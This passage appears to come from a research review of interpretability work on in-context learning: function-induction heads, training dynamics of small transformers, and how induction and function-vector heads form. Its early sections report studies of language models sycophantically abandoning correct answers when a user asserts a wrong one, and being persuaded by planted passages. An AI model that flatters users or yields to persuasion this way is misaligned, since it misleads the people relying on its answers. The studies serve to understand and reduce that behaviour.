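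Halawi and colleagues saw the opposite when they removed heads. Pandey takes the overlap as evidence against a separate induction-head mechanism, but did not test examples with wrong labels, so the two results may concern different heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably carry information about truth rather than about the user's opinion.

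Chen and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the user's opinion itself, using science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1 (8B), they patched in activations from a run without the opinion and found that the opinion began to affect the final position at around layer 12, before the model retrieved any answer. With the logit lens, the effect looks like a later override, because the right and wrong answers separate only after layer 16.

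This doesn't fit the idea of a function applied to a finished answer. The opinion seems to influence which answer the model retrieves, whereas the +1 in off-by-one addition changes a sum the model has already computed. The result also suggests that the logit lens may have missed early effects of the wrong labels in GPT-J too.

The heads that carry the opinion are in the first 17 layers of Llama-3.1, well before the FI heads in layers 23 to 26 of Llama-3. Disabling a few of these earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. They do not behave like typical induction heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

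The resemblance to function induction is closer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" In that case, just four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress it. Some FI heads likewise lower the score of the ordinary sum. But the user's question doesn't indicate what the new answer should be, so the resemblance extends at most to suppressing the old answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also finds heads that attend to the user's disagreement and researchers can use to steer the model's reply.

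Copying better explains another form of influence, persuasion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models on multiple-choice questions with persuasive passages added. They traced the wrong answers to a few attention heads in the middle layers that copy whichever option they attend to. Persuasive keywords change a single feature of the options, which redirects the heads to the wrong one. In Llama-3, restoring only the main head's attention raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 points, nearly as much as the 47.3 points from restoring its whole output.

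Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to these heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points. The corrected models kept at least 95% of their original answers to ordinary factual questions. But the correction also had an unwanted side effect. When the models had to choose the best source for a query, they kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices, even though nobody had tampered with the sources.

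### Beliefs in long contexts

Most of the evidence on shifting beliefs is behavioural. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long interaction. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side.

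A debate about a question can change a model's answer by supplying arguments or a position to repeat. The reading experiment is a slightly better test of whether models infer a function, because the models read works by political and historical figures and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. A general shift in outlook could explain the result, but so could passages that discuss the same issues. Geng and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

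Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a different account, in which examples are evidence for a concept that the model already has. They gave models up to 128 answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how often the next answer matched it. Without any direct changes to the model's activations, their equation is:

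log odds of the concept = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. With invented values of b = −7, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the probability of a matching answer is 5% after four examples, 73% after 16 and 99% after 36. Many examples can seem to have little effect until the behaviour changes quite suddenly. The full equation, which also covers changes to activations, predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern with flipped sentiment labels.

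This account is an alternative to "belief-modifying functions" as a description of behaviour, but it is compatible with many mechanisms. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out the update. In off-by-one addition, the FI heads could be part of the mechanism.

To test Ye and colleagues' hypothesis more directly, a user could repeatedly insist that the right option is the one after the model's choice, then ask a new question without giving an opinion. If the model shifted its answer by one option, it would have inferred a change and applied it, and disabling the FI heads would show whether they were responsible. Gemma-2 relies on these heads when plain examples shift the answers in this way, but none of these studies has tested this shift with a user's opinions.

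## How do small transformers learn to infer a function from examples?

The heads in Gemma-2 show how a fully trained model infers the +1, but not how it learned to. To study that, Ye and colleagues tried to teach off-by-one addition to a model small enough to train from scratch. It learned to add but not to infer the extra step from examples.

The model was a standard transformer with three layers and four attention heads per layer. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with numbers from 0 to 99. Ye and colleagues trained three versions, each on different data, and tested them all on ordinary, off-by-one and off-by-two addition (k = 0, 1 and 2). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

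| Trained on | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 only | 98.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| half k = 0, half k = 1 | 53.7 | 42.3 | 1.7 |
| half k = 0, half k = 2 | 16.0 | 75.7 | 10.6 |

The first row shows that a model of this size can learn addition. In the second row, the model nearly always gives either the ordinary or the off-by-one answer, so it can compute both, but it can't tell from the examples which one is correct. Its two scores add up to 96%, which is within the limit of about 100% for a model that ignores the examples. Such a model would give the same answer to 12+30 in both tests, and that answer could be right in only one of them.

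The model in the third row does badly on the two offsets it saw in training, so its 75.7% on an offset it never saw isn't clear evidence of success. Ye and colleagues think it averages the two offsets it saw. For example, after training on both 1+1=2 and 1+1=4, it tends to answer 3.

This is odd, because 3 was never the right answer in training. Language models usually learn by increasing the probability of the correct answer. If Ye and colleagues trained theirs this way, the best strategy for a model that couldn't distinguish the two tasks was to split its probability between 2 and 4 and give almost none to 3, which this model had not learned to do. Perhaps it represents neighbouring numbers with similar vectors, so that a mix of the vectors for 2 and 4 resembles the vector for 3.

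For the mixture of k = 0 and k = 1, Ye and colleagues also tried adding layers and changing the proportions of the two tasks, but neither helped. They conclude that the model probably needs specific changes to the training data or its order.

### From recall to using the examples

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, had more success with an even simpler model. In their experiment, a task is a table that assigns a label to each of 64 classes of item. There are three tasks, each with its own random assignment. A prompt shows four labeled items from one task, then an unlabeled item that is not among them. The model can't copy the new item's label from the examples, so it has to work out which table the prompt uses and recall the label from that table.

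The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small feed-forward network that predicts the label. Its accuracy rose in three sudden steps, and each time the heads began to attend to different tokens.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | the new item attends to itself | the new item attends to itself |
| 2 | about 75% | the new item attends to the example labels | the new item attends to itself |
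| 3 | 100% | each label attends to the item before it | the new item attends to the example labels |

In phase 1, the model ignores the examples. It has memorised the three possible labels for each item and picks one of them, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 2, it uses the example labels but not the items they belong to. In phase 3, the first layer combines each label with its item, so the second layer can use whole pairs to identify the task.

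Labels can be useful even without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simplified case of two tasks, eight classes and eight labels. Each task uses every label once, and no class has the same label in both tasks. Suppose the new item has label A in the first task and B in the second, and the prompt uses the first task. A can't appear in the examples, because in this task it belongs to the new item. B may appear as another item's label, and if it does, the model can rule out B and answer A.

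The four examples come from the seven other classes. If C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n, the probability that B appears is:

p = 1 − C(6,4)/C(7,4) = 1 − 15/35 = 0.571

If B does not appear, the model has to guess between A and B, and is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore:

0.571 × 1 + 0.429 × 0.5 = 0.786, or 78.6%

With K classes, p simplifies to 4/(K − 1). The expected accuracy falls to 63.3% with 16 classes and 56.5% with 32, because a given label is less likely to be among the four examples. Minegishi and colleagues trained models that could use only the attention patterns of phase 2, and with 8, 16 and 32 classes their accuracy closely matched the formula's predictions. The lower accuracy with more classes also helps explain why the second phase disappears from the full model's training when there are 128 or more classes.

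However, the formula doesn't explain the 75% in the main experiment. It gives only about 53% for two tasks with 64 classes, and three tasks should be harder. In the main experiment, 64 classes also share 32 labels, so seeing a label in an example doesn't rule it out for the new item. One possible explanation is that the random assignment made some labels more common in one task than in another, so the labels alone would give some information about the task.

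A model can reach the last phase without going through the early ones. When Minegishi and colleagues gave a model the attention pattern of phase 3 from the start, its accuracy rose to 100% in a single jump. The full model also skipped the intermediate phases when prompts contained 16 or more examples.

With more than one head per layer, the steps in accuracy disappear. In a model with two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head in each layer kept attending to the new item, as in phase 1, while the other passed through something like phase 2 at around 30,000 training steps and ended up with the phase 3 pattern. In a model with four heads per layer, two kept the phase 1 pattern and two ended up with the phase 3 pattern. A large model could therefore improve smoothly during training even while its circuits change abruptly.

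Ye and colleagues point out that the final circuit resembles theirs. At each label, one head attends to the token before it, like a PT head, and at the end of the prompt another head attends to the labels, like an FI head. Minegishi and colleagues also found signs of this order in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. When it classified film reviews, the example labels attended to their reviews mostly in earlier layers, and the final position attended to the labels mostly in later ones. But these patterns are averages over all the heads in a layer, and the researchers did not test whether the model depended on them.

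The small model's task is also easier than Gemma-2's. It only has to recognise which of three memorised tables is in use, and never has to infer one it hasn't seen.

### Functions that were not in the training data

He, Doshi and colleagues, in *Learning to grok* (2024), tested small transformers on functions missing from their training. They used modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. With 29 as that number, each task has the form:

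z = ax + by (mod 29)

The numbers a and b define the task, so there are 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. If a = 2 and b = 3, the inputs x = 10 and y = 5 give 20 + 15 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 29. A prompt lists up to 32 triples of x, y and z from the same task, and the model has to predict each z without being given a or b.

He and colleagues trained models on between 8 and 512 of the tasks and tested them on others. When trained on few tasks, a model with six transformer blocks (layers) could at best solve those tasks, including with new values of x and y. It began to solve new tasks only when trained on about 256. At around that number, it also became less accurate on the training tasks. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could no longer store every task in its weights and match each prompt to one of them, so it had to work out the function from the examples.

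They identified two methods from the models' answers. The simpler one, ratio matching, works when the new inputs are a multiple of the inputs in an earlier example. In the task above, the inputs (1, 2) give 8, so the inputs (3, 6), which are three times as large, give 3 × 8 = 24. The other method, modular regression, combines several examples. The inputs (1, 0) give 2, and (4, 2) is (1, 2) plus three times (1, 0), so the answer for (4, 2) is 8 + 3 × 2 = 14. Neither method requires the model to work out a and b explicitly.

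A model with two blocks used ratio matching however many examples it had. There are 30 possible ratios, so 31 random examples would cover only about two thirds of new inputs. A model with four blocks also used ratio matching when it had few examples, but switched to regression at around ten examples and then became almost perfect.

Both methods involve multiplication, which the models do with a circular code. Every number in this arithmetic except 0 is a power of 27. For example, 4 is 27² and 16 is 27⁴. Multiplying 4 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 2, which a model can do by rotating around a circle with 28 positions. In the two-block model, the outputs of one first-layer head for all pairs of x and y form a circle made up of smaller circles. This structure broke down in models that had trained on fewer tasks and couldn't solve new ones.

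He and colleagues report that two blocks are the minimum for solving new tasks. The heads in the two-block model suggest why. In the first block, a head attends only to its own position and the two before it, which combines the numbers within an example. A head in the second block then attends to earlier examples and compares them with the new inputs. With a single block, a head would have to compare examples before the numbers within each one had been combined. The experiments cover models with two, four and six blocks, so the main evidence for the minimum is how the heads in the two-block model work, rather than a failed run with one block.

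More blocks do not always help. The six-block model trained on 256 tasks first learned to solve new tasks, then lost that ability as training continued, so He and colleagues had to stop training early to preserve it. They attribute the loss to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The six-block model has enough capacity for the memorising circuit to dominate eventually. When trained on 512 tasks, the model kept its ability to solve new ones.

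### When do models memorise instead?

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains more precisely when such an ability lasts. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They trained each model on sequences from a fixed number, K, of ten-state chains.

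A model can predict these sequences in two ways. It can estimate the probabilities by counting what has followed each state so far, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it memorised for that chain. The second method predicts well from a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

Gibson and colleagues found that two thresholds for K determine which method the model uses.

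- Below the lower threshold, the model memorises the chains and never learns to handle new ones.
- Between the thresholds, it learns to handle new chains but switches to memorising if training continues.
- Above the upper threshold, it appears to keep its ability to handle new chains indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, so with few chains the memorising circuit forms first. Gibson and colleagues think the upper threshold depends on how many chains the model can store. Near that threshold, halving the distance to it makes generalisation last about four times as long.

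The same account would fit the results of He and colleagues. For the six-block model, 256 tasks would lie between the two thresholds and 512 above the upper one. A deeper model can store more, so its upper threshold would be higher. This would explain why it can lose the ability to solve new tasks when a shallower one doesn't. But nobody has measured these thresholds for modular arithmetic.

Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits and found that the general method relies on a form of induction head. The memorising circuit works more like a function vector, condensing the sequence into a representation of the chain that steers the later layers. Finding such a vector in a model therefore does not show that the model can infer new functions, because the vector may only select a memorised one. They add that a circuit that works like a function vector can also generalise in some architectures.

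The ability to learn from context should be more stable if a model can't solve its training problems by memorising. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests this with prompts containing images of handwritten characters and their labels. When each character had the same label throughout training, the models learned early on to read labels from the prompt, but relied on the prompt less as they memorised the labels. When the labels were reassigned in every prompt, the models had no fixed labels to memorise, and all of them reached almost 100% accuracy.

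A transformer with four layers learned to use the prompt sooner than one with twelve. So did a model that started with four layers and grew to twelve during training by duplicating some of its layers.

### Why did off-by-one addition fail?

One explanation for the failure in Ye and colleagues' experiment is that two tasks were too few. Whether they were depends on what the model was supposed to learn.

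A model probably needs to train on many more than two offsets before it can infer one it has never seen. He et al. had to train their models on about 256 tasks before the models could solve new ones. Adding a constant is a much simpler family of functions, so fewer might be enough, but training on only k = 0 and k = 2 does little to favor a general method for finding k.

The mixture of k = 0 and k = 1 only required the model to distinguish two tasks it had seen many times. Minegishi and colleagues' model distinguished three such tasks, and the same three phases appeared whenever there were two or more tasks. With more tasks, the model stayed in the first phase longer before its accuracy jumped again. So having only two tasks can't by itself explain why Ye and colleagues' model failed to tell them apart.

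The number of examples probably isn't the reason either. Their prompts had five examples, compared with four in Minegishi and colleagues' main experiment, and a single correct example is enough to distinguish k = 0 from k = 1.

A better explanation may be that the examples are harder to use. Once Minegishi and colleagues' model has memorised the tables, it only has to recognise a pair. In off-by-one addition, a model has to work out the ordinary sum to find the offset k, so it can learn almost nothing about k from the examples until it can add. The answers alone do not help much either, because a number such as 43 is a possible answer in both tasks.

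In principle, three layers could be just enough. The first could compute the sum at each "=", the second could compare it with the answer that follows, and the third could bring the result of that comparison to the final "=". Three layers would be too few if the addition took more than one. But more layers didn't help, so a lack of depth is probably not the whole explanation.

The training procedure may also have stopped the model too soon. Ye and colleagues halved the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, whenever accuracy on separate test problems had not improved for ten epochs. They stopped training after 50 epochs without improvement, when the learning rate could have fallen about sixteenfold. Minegishi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, and their model's accuracy stayed flat for long periods before it jumped. During such a plateau, the schedule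 Ye and colleagues used would keep lowering the learning rate and then end training. It is not known whether their model would have improved with more time.

He and colleagues had a similar problem. At first, their models made almost no progress, and the loss (the measure of error in training) usually stayed at around 3.0. Guessing at random among 29 numbers gives about 3.4. They got the models to train only by including every task equally often in each batch and giving all the tasks the same inputs in the same positions. For off-by-one addition, that would mean showing the model the same sums with k = 0 and k = 1 side by side, so that only the answers differ. They also chose the training tasks in groups of four that shared values of a or b, because they expected a task to be easier to learn when the model already knows part of it.

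In a related suggestion, Ye and colleagues propose training large models on ordinary addition before introducing off-by-one addition. The model would then already have a reliable sum to compare with each off-by-one answer. The small model would be a good place to test this. Keeping the learning rate constant in one set of runs and adding paired batches in another would show whether the order of the tasks or the training procedure made the difference. Training on a wide range of offsets and testing on ones left out would show whether the model had learned to infer k or only to recognise the values it had seen in training.

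### How induction heads form

Researchers know much more about how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes this process mathematically in a simplified model with two attention layers. The prompt lists item-label pairs, then repeats one item, and the model has to copy that item's label. If all the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can be fully described by how 19 numbers change, whatever the size of the model.

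Only three of them become large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third makes the model output that label. Together they form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly faster than before. They proved that the three always emerge in the same order and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

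In Minegishi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, longer prompts made learning easier. The difference makes sense, because a model that copies has to find the one matching pair, and every extra pair makes that search harder. When all the pairs come from the same task, each extra pair adds evidence about that task. Off-by-one addition is like the second case, since every example contains the same +1.

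In real language models, the training text also affects how soon these heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each piece of training text contributed to particular heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. To check the estimates, they repeated part of the training with up to 10% of the text changed. Removing the most influential pieces delayed or weakened induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating those pieces made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random pieces had little effect.

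The training text that most influenced induction heads was highly repetitive, such as XML files, mathematical documents in LaTeX, database rows and even meaningless repeated strings. A model can predict such text well by copying, which would explain why it encourages heads that copy.

But no small set of documents is essential. The influential pieces mainly affect when the heads develop. The heads eventually became about equally strong with and without the changes, and they still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the text.

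Chen and colleagues also report that the models' ability to learn from context rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Sabry and Belz made induction-like activity appear earlier by adding repeated random tokens, but saw no reliable improvement in learning from examples. Unlike them, Chen and colleagues repeated pieces of real training text, which may teach a model more than how to copy.

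### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Copying can't produce the +1, so it is more relevant here how models develop heads that represent a task, called function-vector (FV) heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and FV heads through the training of seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and quickly reached full strength. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. These times are approximate because the researchers had only eight snapshots of each model.

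Many of the strongest FV heads started out as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. Some had initially been as strong at induction as the heads that went on to specialise in it. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations. The first is that induction heads are precursors to FV heads. A model finds the simpler induction mechanism early, and some of these heads later develop into FV heads, which are more effective for learning tasks from examples. This explanation fits the order in which the heads appear and the fact that induction heads become FV heads but not the reverse. It doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores.

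The second explanation is that these heads still perform induction but combine it with something else. Their induction scores would fall because their attention is divided among several jobs. If the combination were essential, FV heads with little sign of induction should matter less. But removing only those heads considerably reduced the models' performance on tasks with examples, which favours the first explanation.

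No one has tested either explanation directly. The correlation could also arise because both kinds of head attend to similar places, such as the answers in earlier examples. A head that already attends there may only need to change what it writes to switch from one kind to the other. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. If they did, induction heads would not be a necessary step.

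In models that gain layers during training, early heads can shape later ones. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, most of the strong induction heads in such a model descend from heads that already behaved as induction heads when the model was shallower. Duplicating layers spreads copies of these heads through the model. This doesn't explain how induction heads turn into other kinds of heads.

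### How FI heads might form

None of these studies followed FI heads through the training of a large model. Ye and colleagues leave this to future work and ask whether FI heads, too, might develop from induction heads. Both kinds of head attend to the same positions in off-by-one prompts, so an induction head would already attend to the right ones. It would have to write a shift instead of promoting the earlier answers, and it would need heads in earlier layers to supply the difference between each answer and the ordinary sum.

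Llama-2's imperfect function induction heads may hint at an intermediate stage of learning. But Llama-2 is a separate model, not an earlier version of one that does the task well, so its heads may just be a poor version of the circuit.

Researchers could test whether function induction (FI) heads begin as induction heads by using saved snapshots of a model that eventually learns off-by-one addition. At each snapshot, they would measure the model's accuracy and the induction scores of the heads that end up as FI heads. If those heads began as induction heads, their scores should be high early on and fall as the model starts to apply the +1.

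Chen and colleagues' method could then help identify the training text responsible. Ye and colleagues suggest that puzzles and riddles might contribute, and repeating or removing such text would test this. Chen and colleagues have already used their method to find influential text for OLMo-2, including a 7-billion-parameter version, which is about the size of the models that contain FI heads. But retraining models that large was too expensive for them, so confirming the text's effect would cost much more than finding the text.
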